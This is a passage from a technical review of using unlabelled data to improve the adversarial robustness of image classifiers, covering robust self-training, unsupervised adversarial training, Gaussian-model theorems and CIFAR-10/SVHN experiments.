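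Labels are still necessary, because a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly stable but has no use. Training must also keep the standard error low. Zhai and colleagues use the standard bound on that error, which is the error on the labelled training set plus a term that depends on the richness of the class of classifiers and the number of labelled examples. Their theorem leaves the stability term as a probability over the true distribution of inputs, so it does not establish how many unlabelled inputs a learner needs before stability on those inputs carries over to new ones. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had failed at exactly this step. The decomposition therefore shows which part of the problem can do without labels, but not that a realistic amount of unlabelled data solves it.

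### Robust self-training

The method of Carmon and colleagues adapts ordinary self-training:

1. Train a network on the labelled data in the ordinary way, with no adversary.
2. Use this network to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled input.
3. Train a final network with a robust loss on the labelled and pseudo-labelled data together. A weight sets how much the pseudo-labelled part counts, since its labels are less reliable and its images may be less relevant.

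The first step leaves out the adversary because only the final network has to be robust. The first network only has to classify unmodified images, and ordinary training produces better classifiers of such images than adversarial training does.

Carmon and colleagues use TRADES as the robust loss, so a pseudo-label enters only the cross-entropy term on the unmodified image, not the divergence term. In a variant for certified accuracy, they replace the worst perturbation with random Gaussian noise and average the divergence over it, because a network that is stable under such noise suits randomised smoothing.

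### Fixed targets and online targets

Uesato and colleagues call their approach unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). It adds a weighted loss on unlabelled images to the usual adversarial loss on labelled ones. They propose two losses for the unlabelled images.

With fixed targets (UAT-FT), a base classifier trained on the labelled data supplies a pseudo-label $\hat y(x)$ once, before adversarial training begins. The loss is the cross-entropy between this label and the network's prediction on the perturbed image:

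$$\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} -\log p_\theta\big(\hat y(x) \mid x'\big).$$

UAT-FT is nearly the same algorithm as robust self-training, except that it uses the adversarial loss of Mądry and colleagues where Carmon and colleagues use TRADES.

With online targets (UAT-OT), there is no base classifier. The network's own current prediction on $x$ is the target for its prediction on $x'$:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big),$$

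where $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that stays constant during the update. Each update therefore pulls the prediction on the perturbed image towards the prediction on the clean one, and the loss exerts no pull in the other direction. The same divergence appears in virtual adversarial training, an earlier method for improving standard accuracy with unlabelled data, but that method finds $x'$ with a single step and Uesato and colleagues use several steps of PGD.

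Suppose the base classifier labels a picture "cat", and the network in training gives it a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". UAT-FT trains the network to predict "cat" with full confidence everywhere in the ball, while UAT-OT trains it to keep the 60/40 split there. If the picture shows a dog, UAT-FT trains the network on a wrong label, whereas UAT-OT only leaves an existing mistake uncorrected. If it shows a cat, UAT-FT passes on something the base classifier learned from the labelled data, which UAT-OT cannot do directly. Uesato and colleagues also combine the two losses and call the result UAT++. Either loss can also be applied to labelled images by ignoring their labels.

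The practical algorithm of Zhai and colleagues combines features of these two methods. Its target is a single class, as in UAT-FT, but that class is whichever one the network being trained currently predicts, so it can change from one step to the next.

### Soft labels weighted by an adversarial loss

*Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) uses a different adversary, one that shifts the whole distribution of the data. The shift is limited in Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, so the adversary can move some inputs a long way if it moves others very little. In the computation, a penalty on the distance moved replaces this limit. The adversarial loss $\phi(x, y)$ is the highest value of the loss minus this penalty that the adversary can reach by moving the example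 $(x, y)$, with the loss measured at the new position.

An unlabelled input has no $y$, so the algorithm computes $\phi(x, y)$ for every possible class, with a separate attack for each. It then weights the classes by

$$q(y) = \frac{e^{\lambda \phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda \phi(x,y')}}$$

and updates the network on all the attacked versions in these proportions. The weights are soft labels, because they spread the input over several classes instead of choosing one.

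The number λ sets how heavily the learner relies on its own model when weighting the possible labels. Suppose two classes have adversarial losses of 0.5 and 2. With λ = −1, the class with the lower loss gets a weight of 0.82. With λ = −3 it gets 0.99, which is close to an ordinary pseudo-label. With λ = 0 both classes get 0.5, and with λ = +1 the class with the lower loss gets only 0.18, so the network trains mostly on the label with the higher loss. Najafi and colleagues call negative values optimistic and positive values pessimistic.

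The other three groups choose the target from the clean image. Najafi and colleagues also take the attack into account, so a class that the network can still predict under attack gets more weight than one that is only likely on the clean image. With ten classes and labels for a tenth of the data, this can make training take up to 9.1 times as long as the fully supervised version of the method. They suggest trying only the most plausible classes for each input, which often worked better and faster in their experiments.

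### Self-training in the Gaussian model

Among these methods, only self-training and a procedure based on principal components come with a count of the unlabelled inputs they need, and only in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Write an input in that model as $x_i = y_i\theta^\star + e_i$, where $e_i$ is the noise. The learner averages its labelled examples to get a classifier $w$, as before, and gives each of $m$ unlabelled inputs the pseudo-label $\hat y_i$, the sign of $\langle w, x_i \rangle$. The final classifier averages the unlabelled inputs in the same way:

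$$\hat w = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat y_i x_i = \Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat y_i y_i\Big)\theta^\star + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat y_i e_i.$$

The product $\hat y_i y_i$ is +1 when a pseudo-label is right and −1 when it is wrong. If a share $p$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the bracket equals $1 - 2p$. Each wrong pseudo-label cancels a right one, so the signal shrinks by a factor that doesn't depend on $m$.

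The noise is harder to analyse, because each pseudo-label depends on the noise in its own input. Carmon and colleagues rotate the coordinate system until one axis points along $w$. The pseudo-label depends only on the input's position along that axis, so it is independent of the noise along the other $d - 1$ axes. Multiplying independent normal noise by +1 or −1 leaves its distribution unchanged, so the averaged noise along each of those axes has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt m$, exactly as it would with correct labels.

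Multiplying $\hat w$ by a positive constant does not change its decisions, so we can divide it by $1-2p$. This gives $\theta^\star$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\big((1-2p)\sqrt m\big)$, the same as $(1-2p)^2 m$ correctly labelled examples would give. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore raise the number of inputs needed by a constant factor of $1/(1-2p)^2$.

In the earlier example with a million coordinates, the classifier learned from one labelled example was right on 87% of unmodified inputs. Its pseudo-labels shrink the signal by a factor of 0.73, so each unlabelled input is worth 0.54 of a labelled one. The closed form for robust accuracy then gives:

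| Inputs averaged | Robust accuracy with true labels | Robust accuracy with pseudo-labels from one labelled example |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 46% | 3% |
| 64 | 97% | 40% |
| 100 | about 100% | 90% |
| 200 | about 100% | about 100% |

These figures assume the average share of wrong pseudo-labels. With only 100 inputs, chance variation in the number of wrong labels can change robust accuracy a lot. It would be 97% with 10 wrong labels and 70% with 17. With 200 inputs, this variation has little effect.

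Even perfect pseudo-labels would reduce the number of inputs needed here by only a factor of 1.9, and four labelled examples already produce pseudo-labels that are about 99% correct.

### The theorems

Carmon and colleagues prove the general result for a problem in which $n_0$ labelled examples bring the standard error down to at most one third, which is a modest standard. Given those $n_0$ labels and at least

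$$288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$$

unlabelled inputs, self-training has an expected robust error of at most 0.1%, provided that $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ exceeds some constant. With labelled data only, their bound for the same robust error is $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$ examples. The two bounds grow in the same way and differ by a factor of 72. Half of this factor of 72 comes from a cautious step in the proof, which relies only on $1-2p$ being at least 1/6 and so allows for 36 times as many inputs. For a million coordinates, $n_0 = 1$ and ε = 0.25, the bound is 18,000 unlabelled inputs, although a couple of hundred are enough in the example, where the noise is almost the same.

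Uesato and colleagues prove a similar theorem for self-training with a single labelled example. With high probability, the robust error is at most 1% if the number of unlabelled inputs is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. They keep the 2018 condition that σ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$, so their theorem has the same weakness, which is that one labelled example is already enough for robustness unless $d$ is enormous.

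Neither theorem reduces the total number of inputs needed. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for a learner that sees every label, and hiding labels cannot make learning easier, so any algorithm still needs at least order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ inputs. In this model, the extra inputs that robustness requires can all be unlabelled. The theorems also apply only in the model's narrow regime, and CIFAR-10 lies far outside it.

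### Finding the direction without labels

Zhai and colleagues use the unlabelled inputs of the Gaussian model before looking at any label. The two classes are centred at $\theta^\star$ and $-\theta^\star$, so the inputs spread out far more along the line through these centres than in any other direction. In the example, the variance is about 1,000,900 along that line and 900 across it. The learner looks for the unit vector $v$ that maximises

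$$\sum_i \langle v, x_i\rangle^2.$$

This vector is the first principal component of the data. Squaring removes the sign, so the sum is the same whichever class each input belongs to.

The principal component gives the direction of $\theta^\star$ but not which end belongs to the positive class. One labelled input is enough to decide this. Once $v$ is close to the right direction, the input's position along it is about 1,000 or −1,000 in the running example, with a standard deviation of 30, so the learner would practically never choose the wrong end. This method uses the label only to choose between the two ends, whereas self-training uses it to produce a rough classifier that is wrong on 13% of inputs.

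Zhai and colleagues' theorem gives a robust error of at most 1% for any ε up to ½, but it requires a number of unlabelled inputs of order $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. This requirement may reflect the proof more than the method, because the proof uses a general theorem about estimating covariances that assumes more inputs than coordinates. That general theorem's bound on the error in the direction includes a term of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ for $n$ unlabelled inputs. Since $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt d$, a large enough multiple of $\sqrt d$ inputs would already make this term small. Carmon and colleagues also remark that principal components would work in this model. They compare their procedure to two steps of expectation–maximisation, a classical algorithm that alternates between guessing the labels and re-estimating the class centres.

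### A usable initial classifier

Self-training works only if the initial classifier is clearly better than chance. In the Gaussian model, an unlabelled input is worth one ninth of a labelled one if a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and one hundredth if 45% are wrong. At 50% the signal disappears, and beyond that the final classifier learns the classes the wrong way round. Robust image classification seemed a promising use of self-training because a network trained on the CIFAR-10 labels was already about 95% accurate on unmodified images, so it could provide good pseudo-labels even though it wasn't robust.

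Wrong pseudo-labels probably do less harm in the Gaussian model than they do with images. In the example, self-training raises standard accuracy from 87% to nearly 100%, because the final classifier is an average and the initial classifier's mistakes have almost nothing in common except their position along $w$. A neural network's mistakes can follow a pattern. If the base classifier labels every deer in tall grass a horse, the pseudo-labels are wrong but consistent, and a large network can learn them. Uesato and colleagues therefore expect UAT-FT, given enough unlabelled images, to recover a smoothed version of the base classifier, which predicts the same labels on clean images and is more stable around them. Pseudo-labels can then raise robust accuracy towards the base classifier's standard accuracy, but there is little reason to expect them to raise it much further.

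Najafi and colleagues give a more general condition of this kind. Their bound on the adversarial loss holds only if the labelled share of the data exceeds a "minimum supervision ratio", which depends on the class of models, the distribution and λ. For an optimistic learner, the ratio can be small if the inputs carry a lot of information about their labels and some model in the class captures it. If the inputs carry none, the ratio approaches 1 and optimism is unsafe. A learner can always meet the condition by making λ large enough, because the ratio falls to zero for a fully pessimistic learner, but this raises the training loss and therefore the bound. The guarantee therefore formally covers every case, but it is informative only when the unlabelled inputs help to identify the classes.

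### Unlabelled inputs from the right distribution

The stability term is an average over the inputs on which the classifier will be tested, so making the classifier stable around other inputs may not reduce it. Many images from the web belong to none of the classes. Carmon and colleagues model this by assuming that only a share α of the unlabelled inputs comes from the two classes and that the rest is noise centred at zero.

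The initial classifier also gives the irrelevant inputs pseudo-labels. These inputs add as much noise to $\hat w$ as the relevant ones but no signal, so the signal is multiplied by a further factor of α. The learner therefore needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many unlabelled inputs in total. A share α of these is relevant, so the number of relevant inputs grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$. If half the inputs are irrelevant, reaching 90% robust accuracy in the running example takes about 400 unlabelled inputs instead of 100, of which 200 are relevant. If only a tenth are relevant, it takes 10,000, of which 1,000 are relevant.

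Carmon and colleagues prove that self-training can't avoid this requirement. For at least one choice of $\theta^\star$, self-training with fewer unlabelled inputs than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}/\alpha^2$ has an expected robust error of at least $\frac12(1 - 1/d)$, the same near-chance level as in the 2018 lower bound. They add that similar conclusions would hold if the irrelevant inputs had a nonzero mean, as long as it was nearly orthogonal to $\theta^\star$.

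The bound applies to a learner that uses every input it collects. A learner that could identify and discard the irrelevant inputs would need only the original 100 relevant ones. Filtering a web collection before training can therefore help more than enlarging it, even if the filter discards some useful images. In the half-relevant example, a filter that removed all the irrelevant inputs and mistakenly removed half of the relevant ones would leave the learner no worse off.

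## Experiments with unlabelled images

The 2019 papers tested the argument on images in two ways. Some experiments hid most of the labels in a labelled dataset and measured how far robust accuracy fell. Others kept every label and added new images from the web. Hiding labels shows how much the labels contribute to robust accuracy when the images stay the same. Adding images is closer to how people would use the method in practice.

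### Hiding the labels

Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and used another 32,000 without labels. On SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and used 60,000 images without labels. Carmon and colleagues kept all 73,000 labels of the main SVHN training set and hid the labels of the 531,000 extra images. In each case the researchers also trained one network on the labelled images alone, and another on all the images with their true labels. The robust accuracies were:

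| Experiment | Labelled images only | Unlabelled images added | Same images, all labelled | Share of the labelled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| SVHN, 73,000 labels | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |

The ℓ∞ budgets were 8/255, 0.01 and 4/255 respectively, so the accuracies in the two SVHN rows are not comparable. The last column is the gain from unlabelled images divided by the gain from the same images with labels. For CIFAR-10, these gains were 21.6 and 23.0 points.

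These shares are a little lower than the ones Uesato and colleagues report. They claim over 95% of the improvement for CIFAR-10 in their abstract, and give 97.6% for CIFAR-10 and 97.9% for SVHN in the text. The figures in the text match the final accuracy with unlabelled images divided by the final accuracy with labels (54.1/55.5 is 97.5%, and 84.4/86.2 is 97.9%). That ratio doesn't measure improvement, since even the CIFAR-10 network trained without the extra images would get 59%. The corrected shares of 94% and 91% still support the main claim that most of the benefit of more data comes from the images.

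The CIFAR-10 experiment trained on 4,000 labels but used 14,000 in total. Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 labelled training images from each dataset for validation and used them to tune the learning-rate schedule. This doesn't favour the unlabelled images over the labelled ones, but someone who had only 4,000 labels would have to tune the training on some of those, or not tune it at all.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.9% with 2,000 training labels and 47.7% with 1,000. The result with 1,000 labels is still 15 points above the robust accuracy with 4,000 labels and no unlabelled images.

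The SVHN experiment of Carmon and colleagues is a fairly easy test of pseudo-labels. The extra SVHN images are easier to classify than the test images, and the first network, trained on 73,000 labels, mislabelled only 1.6% of the extra images. The final network therefore learned from nearly the same labels as it would have if none had been hidden. The CIFAR-10 experiment is a harder test, because a first network trained on 4,000 images makes many more mistakes.

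Uesato and colleagues also ran a few short experiments with ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10, again with 4,000 labels. At a radius of 0.435, accuracy was 47.3% with labelled images only, 66.3% with unlabelled images added and 70.3% with all labels, so the unlabelled images recovered 83% of the gain from the extra labels. At a radius of 0.87, the paper reports 32.7%, 55.2% and 53.9% for the same three conditions. The last two figures are probably swapped, since the text describes the unlabelled result as almost matching the labelled one and as a gain of 21 points. If they are swapped, the unlabelled images recovered 94% of the gain.

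The results above from Uesato and colleagues all use UAT++, which combines fixed and online targets. Online targets alone were the weakest variant but added 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN. Fixed targets did clearly better than online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, and about equally well on SVHN. Virtual adversarial training, which uses a single-step attack, scored 6.4 points below online targets on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points below on SVHN, so the strength of the attack during training matters for unlabelled images too. The other two groups of 2019 also hid labels in existing datasets, and Zhai and colleagues report better robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

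### Wrong pseudo-labels

To test how much pseudo-label quality matters, Uesato and colleagues divided 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half. They used the first half to train base classifiers and the second half, in which 4,000 images kept their true labels and 16,000 received pseudo-labels, to train robust networks. A base classifier trained on all 20,000 images of the first half had an error rate of 7%, and one trained on only 500 had an error rate of 48%. In separate runs, they replaced a chosen share of the labels with random wrong classes.

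Robust accuracy changed little while the share of wrong labels stayed below about 20%, whichever way the errors arose. When half the labels were random errors, it fell by less than 10 points and remained 8.0 points above the best method without unlabelled images. With the base classifier that was wrong 48% of the time, the advantage was 6.3 points. (The paper's own summary attaches the 8.0 to the base classifier, but that figure belongs to the random errors.)

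Random errors are easier to tolerate because they are spread across the wrong classes. If half the pictures of deer get a random wrong label, each of the nine wrong classes receives only about 6% of the pictures, and "deer" is still by far the most common label. A base classifier tends to repeat the same errors, so its wrong labels are less spread out.

Ordinary training was much more sensitive to such consistent mistakes. Standard accuracy fell by about 0.78 points for each additional point of error in the base classifier's labels. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the stability term, which accounts for most of the robust error on CIFAR-10. Training on a picture of a deer labelled "horse" teaches the network the wrong class, but also to give one answer throughout the ball around that picture. Another possible reason is that these networks fail on nearly half the test images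 under attack, so some wrong labels concern images on which the network would have failed regardless.

### Choosing images from 80 Million Tiny Images

Hiding a dataset's labels can't improve on the best result for that dataset, because the images were already available with labels. Both groups took new images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators built it by entering about 75,000 words into image search engines, and nobody checked the results. CIFAR-10 also comes from this collection, so the new images have the same origin and format as the test images. Uesato and colleagues call the collection "uncurated", which is accurate for the collection as a whole, but both groups selected images from it with the help of networks trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels.

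Uesato and colleagues selected their images in four steps:

1. They removed about a million images that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image.
2. They kept only images whose search word was the name of a CIFAR-10 class or of a kind of thing within it, such as a breed of dog. This left about 2 million images, of which 1 million were for "dog" and only about 50,000 for "deer" or "frog".
3. A network trained on CIFAR-10, with 96.0% standard accuracy, gave each image a probability of belonging to the class its search word suggested. They discarded images with a probability below one half.
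4. They took the 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 most probable images in each class, to make sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000. Some classes had fewer than 50,000 suitable images, so the largest set contains duplicates.

The first step lowered robust accuracy by between 0.5 and 2 points compared with an earlier version of the paper, which removed only exact copies of test images.

Carmon and colleagues ignored the search words when they made their final selection. They trained a network to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else, using a million random images from the collection as examples of the eleventh. The network could tell CIFAR-10 images from the rest with 93.8% accuracy. After removing near-copies of test images, they ran the network over the roughly 66 million images that remained and kept the 50,000 most confident predictions for each class. Many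 of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal. Carmon and colleagues left these errors in, partly because unlabelled data in other applications would be imperfect too.

They chose which saved version of the selection network to use by measuring its accuracy on data that included the CIFAR-10 test set. This departs slightly from good practice, but the accuracy measured only how well the network could tell whether an image came from CIFAR-10, and the final robust network was never trained on the test images.

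### Results with the added images

Carmon and colleagues used robust self-training with 500,000 added images and reached 62.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 55.4% for the published TRADES network under the same attack. Standard accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% against 84.9%. They tuned the attack, PGD with 40 steps and five random starts, to lower their own network's accuracy as much as possible. Ordinary self-training on the same images reached 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the images improve robustness only when combined with a robust loss.

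Carmon and colleagues also trained their own architecture on the CIFAR-10 labels alone, because the published TRADES network is slightly larger than theirs. With the training settings from their main experiment, it reached only 50.8%, because robust accuracy began to fall towards the end of training. With the settings from the TRADES paper and the best version saved during training, it reached 54.1%. The added images therefore raised robust accuracy by about 8 points for the same architecture. Stronger data augmentation, which creates varied copies of the labelled images, did not match this gain. One of the two popular schemes they tried raised their 50,000-image baseline from 47.5% to 51.2%, and the other had no effect.

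The self-trained network did not beat TRADES under a different attack, by Carlini and Wagner, scoring 64.9% on 1,000 test images while TRADES scored 65.0%. PGD lowered the accuracy of TRADES almost 10 points further, so the Carlini–Wagner figure is a loose upper bound on its accuracy under attack and is weak evidence of which network is more robust. The result does show that the size of a gain can depend heavily on the attack.

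Uesato and colleagues' results show the same dependence more clearly. Their weaker attack was PGD with 20 steps, which they call iterated FGSM. Their stronger attack, MultiTargeted, runs a separate attack towards each of the nine wrong classes, with 200 steps and 20 random starts for each, and keeps the most damaging result. This helps because a single attack can use its steps raising the score of one wrong class when another would have been easier to reach.

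| Training | Depth | Standard accuracy | 20-step PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++, 100,000 added images | 34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++, 200,000 added images | 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++, 500,000 added images | 34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++, 200,000 added images | 70 | 86.75% | 62.89% | 55.04% |
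| UAT++, 200,000 added images | 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

At the same depth as TRADES, adding 200,000 images raised robust accuracy by 5.07 points under the weaker attack but only 0.77 points under the stronger one. The gain of nearly 4 points reported in the paper's abstract is the difference in robust accuracy between TRADES and the deepest network. About 3 of those points appeared when the depth increased from 34 to 106 layers.

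Depth alone was not necessarily responsible. Uesato and colleagues turned to deeper networks because, with the larger training set, robust accuracy was low even on the training images. The extra data had shifted the difficulty from generalisation to capacity, and a deeper network may be able to use data that a shallower one can't. Separating the effects of depth and data would require a 106-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which the comparison lacks. In the 34-layer comparison, the UAT++ network is also at a slight disadvantage because it is narrower than the TRADES one, and the two methods use different losses. UAT++ gained 6.25 points under MultiTargeted over Uesato and colleagues' own 34-layer network, which they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 alone with the same inner attack.

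The two groups' best networks score 63.1% and 63.65% under the 20-step attack. But Carmon and colleagues measured their 7-point gain with attacks that aim at no particular class, so it shouldn't be compared with the 0.77 points that Uesato and colleagues measured with MultiTargeted.

### What the pseudo-labels add

If the added images help only by making predictions more stable, a method that never assigns them a class should do nearly as well as self-training. Carmon and colleagues tested this by applying only the divergence term of the TRADES loss to the 500,000 images. The resulting model reached 56.5% robust accuracy, about 2 points above their matched baseline without added images. Self-training with pseudo-labels beat the same baseline by about 8 points.

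So most of the gain in this experiment depended on the pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues suggest two reasons. The pseudo-labels came from a network that was 96% accurate on test images, so they carried good information about the classes. A robust network never becomes very accurate on unmodified images, so its own predictions are poor targets to learn from. The result also fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that fixed targets worked better than online ones on CIFAR-10. They also showed that pseudo-labels can be quite inaccurate and still help, which is compatible with accurate ones helping more.

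Training without fixed pseudo-labels can also fail altogether. A network is perfectly stable if it gives every class the same probability on every unlabelled image, and Uesato and colleagues saw their networks learn to do this when the target predictions could change during an update. Test accuracy then stayed close to chance even on unmodified images. Holding the target constant during each update, or using fixed pseudo-labels, prevented this failure. They describe this as an informal observation that may depend on their setup. Carmon and colleagues found no difference between training with and without a constant target. They also tried adding a term that penalises uncertain predictions on unlabelled images, and robust accuracy fell steadily as they increased its weight, from 53.6% to 15.4% in a smaller network.

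### Irrelevant images, fewer images and fewer labels

The Gaussian model of the previous section predicts that irrelevant inputs make self-training less efficient but not useless. Carmon and colleagues tested this by replacing part of their 500,000 images with random ones from the same collection, which rarely show any of the ten classes. For this test they used a smaller network, with a baseline of 52.1%. Completely irrelevant images brought almost no gain in robust accuracy but did no harm. Sets with 50% relevant images still helped noticeably, and sets with 80% gave results close to those of the full selection, which was itself probably only 90 to 95% relevant by the researchers' estimate.

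Uesato and colleagues tested a milder difference by repeating the experiment with 4,000 labels and taking the 32,000 unlabelled images from their Tiny Images selection instead of from CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy dropped from 54.1% to 48.6%. The selected images recovered about 70% of the gain from labelled CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94% for unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. This 5.5-point drop is large, given that the selected images came from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10 and had already been filtered with a CIFAR-10 classifier.

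Carmon and colleagues found that adding 100,000 images gave about half the gain of adding 500,000, so the gain grew more slowly than the number of images. They caution against extending this trend, because they used the same training settings for every amount, and with 40,000 images the network did worse than the baseline. They also kept the number of training steps fixed to save computing time. In the main experiment, training used each CIFAR-10 image about 100 times but each added image only about 10 times, so longer training might have increased the gain from the larger sets.

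When Uesato and colleagues went from 200,000 to 500,000 images, robust accuracy fell by about 4 points under both attacks, and standard accuracy fell by 7.5. They attribute this to a larger share of irrelevant images. Their reliance on search words may have contributed, because it left few candidates for some classes, so they had to accept doubtful images and repeat others. Carmon and colleagues could draw on the whole collection for every class and saw no comparable drop at 500,000. But the two groups also used different losses and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image selection.

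Carmon and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 labels, from 2,000 to 32,000. They trained the pseudo-labelling network on the labelled images alone and added the remaining CIFAR-10 images to the 500,000 unlabelled ones. With 8,000 labels, robust accuracy was slightly higher than that of the baseline trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images. With 2,000 labels, it was about 2 points lower than the baseline. When labels were this scarce, the final network was also slightly more accurate on unmodified images than the pseudo-labelling network, so it did more than reproduce that network's labels.

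However, all 50,000 labels had gone into training the network that selected the 500,000 images. Carmon and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a selection network trained on fewer labels would have been only slightly worse, which their relevance experiment suggests would matter little. That is plausible for 8,000 labels but less certain for 2,000, where the selection network would have had only 200 examples of each class. The same caveat applies to the experiment in which Uesato and colleagues combined 4,000 labels with selected Tiny Images.

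### Images from other sources

Most datasets are not part of a larger collection that can supply more similar images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore gathered new images by searching Bing for words related to the CIFAR-10 classes. The resulting set, Cheap-10, contains 500,000 images and took only hours to collect. A network trained on CIFAR-10 predicted the Cheap-10 labels with only 68% accuracy, because the images differ from those in CIFAR-10 and many search results are poor.

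They pseudo-labelled these images and trained a network with Carmon and colleagues' architecture and type of loss. It reached 58.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD. This is 3.4 points above the 55.4% of TRADES, about half the gain from the same number of selected Tiny Images. The comparison is approximate because the attacks may differ in detail, but it suggests that a good part of the 2019 improvement came from using images so similar to the test set, and that less similar images also help.

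On SVHN, Deng and colleagues controlled the difference by adding random noise to the extra images before training. Robust accuracy was higher with the noisy images than without extra images, but the advantage shrank as the noise grew.

The Gaussian model also extends to unlabelled classes whose centres differ from those of the labelled classes. The results depend on how far each centre has moved, divided by the distance between the two unlabelled centres. If the unlabelled centres are 10 apart and each lies 2 away from the corresponding labelled centre, the ratio is 0.2. When the ratio is below a certain constant, which is at most ¼, a fixed number of labels and on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d\,\log d$ unlabelled inputs are enough for a robust error of at most 1% in high dimensions. Apart from the logarithm, this is the same requirement as for inputs from the right distribution. If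 ratios of ½ or more are allowed, self-training can end with a robust error of at least 49% in the worst case. This happens, for example, when the unlabelled classes differ along a direction at right angles to the one that separates the labelled classes, because the averaging method then learns a difference that is irrelevant to the task.

Deng and colleagues claim that shifted unlabelled inputs can work better than inputs from the labelled data's distribution. In their example, every entry of the class centre is 2ε in the labelled data and ε in the unlabelled data, and they prove that the shifted inputs give a robust error no higher than unshifted inputs would. But both centres point in the same direction, and a linear classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weights, so with enough data the two classifiers become the same. The example is better evidence that this kind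 of shift is harmless than that it helps.

A more useful result applies when the classes differ in only $m$ of the $d$ coordinates, and the same $m$ matter in both sources. The learner can then use the unlabelled inputs to find these coordinates, even when the centres are far apart. It then learns a robust classifier from the labelled data, using only those coordinates. The number of labels it needs is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt m\,\log d$, so it depends mainly on $m$. If 10,000 out of a million coordinates matter, $\sqrt m$ is 100, whereas $\sqrt d$ is 1,000.

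*Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues, 2023) studies the trade-off between labelled and unlabelled inputs when one labelled input is not enough even for standard accuracy. The method trains on the labelled inputs against an adversary that shifts the whole distribution, as Najafi and colleagues do. It also penalises unlabelled inputs close to the decision boundary, which pushes the boundary away from regions where inputs are crowded.

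For two Gaussian classes, $m$ labelled inputs and $n$ unlabelled ones, they bound how far the adversarial loss exceeds the best possible value. Leaving out constants and the terms for the confidence level, the bound is

$$\gamma\sqrt{\frac dm\left(\alpha\big(\|\mu_0\|_2^2+\sigma_0^2\big)+\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n+m}}\right)}+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the class centre and the noise of the labelled data, α measures how far the unlabelled distribution has shifted, and γ is the penalty on the adversary's movements. In this bound, more unlabelled inputs reduce the term with $n$ but not the term with α, which only more labelled inputs reduce.

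For the ordinary loss, Saberi and colleagues find that their error bound is smaller than the usual one for labelled data alone if α is at most of order $d/m$ and $n$ is at least of order $m^2/d$. With 200 dimensions and 1,000 labels, that would require around 5,000 unlabelled inputs, ignoring constants. This compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't guarantee that the actual error will be lower.

In a simulation by Saberi and colleagues with 200 dimensions, training on 10 labelled inputs alone gave an accuracy of 59%. Adding 10,000 unlabelled inputs raised it to 82%, or to 81% if those inputs came from a shifted distribution, while 10,000 labelled inputs gave 83%. They also trained a classifier to recognise tumours in images of colon tissue, using images of lymph nodes as the unlabelled data. With 50 labels, adding 3,000 lymph-node images raised accuracy from 82% to 87%, while 32,000 labels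 gave 94%. Saberi and colleagues mention no attack in either experiment, so these are gains in ordinary accuracy and don't show whether images from a different organ would also make the classifier more robust.

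## Self-supervised training for robustness

Self-supervised training doesn't need a first classifier to pseudo-label the images, but it still uses labels afterwards to teach the network the classes. The amount of labelled training at that stage varies a lot between papers, and some results that look label-free rely on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

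### Predicting rotations during adversarial training

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, kept the usual adversarial training and gave the network a second output, which predicts how far a program has turned the picture (by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). The training loss becomes

$$L(\theta, x', y) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{r} L_{\text{rot}}\big(\theta, R_r(x'), r\big),$$

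where $x'$ is the perturbed image, $R_r$ turns it by the angle $r$, and λ is 0.5. The class $y$ appears only in the first term. Their reason for choosing this task is that a network can often recognise a zebra by its texture, but it needs the zebra's shape to know which way up the picture is.

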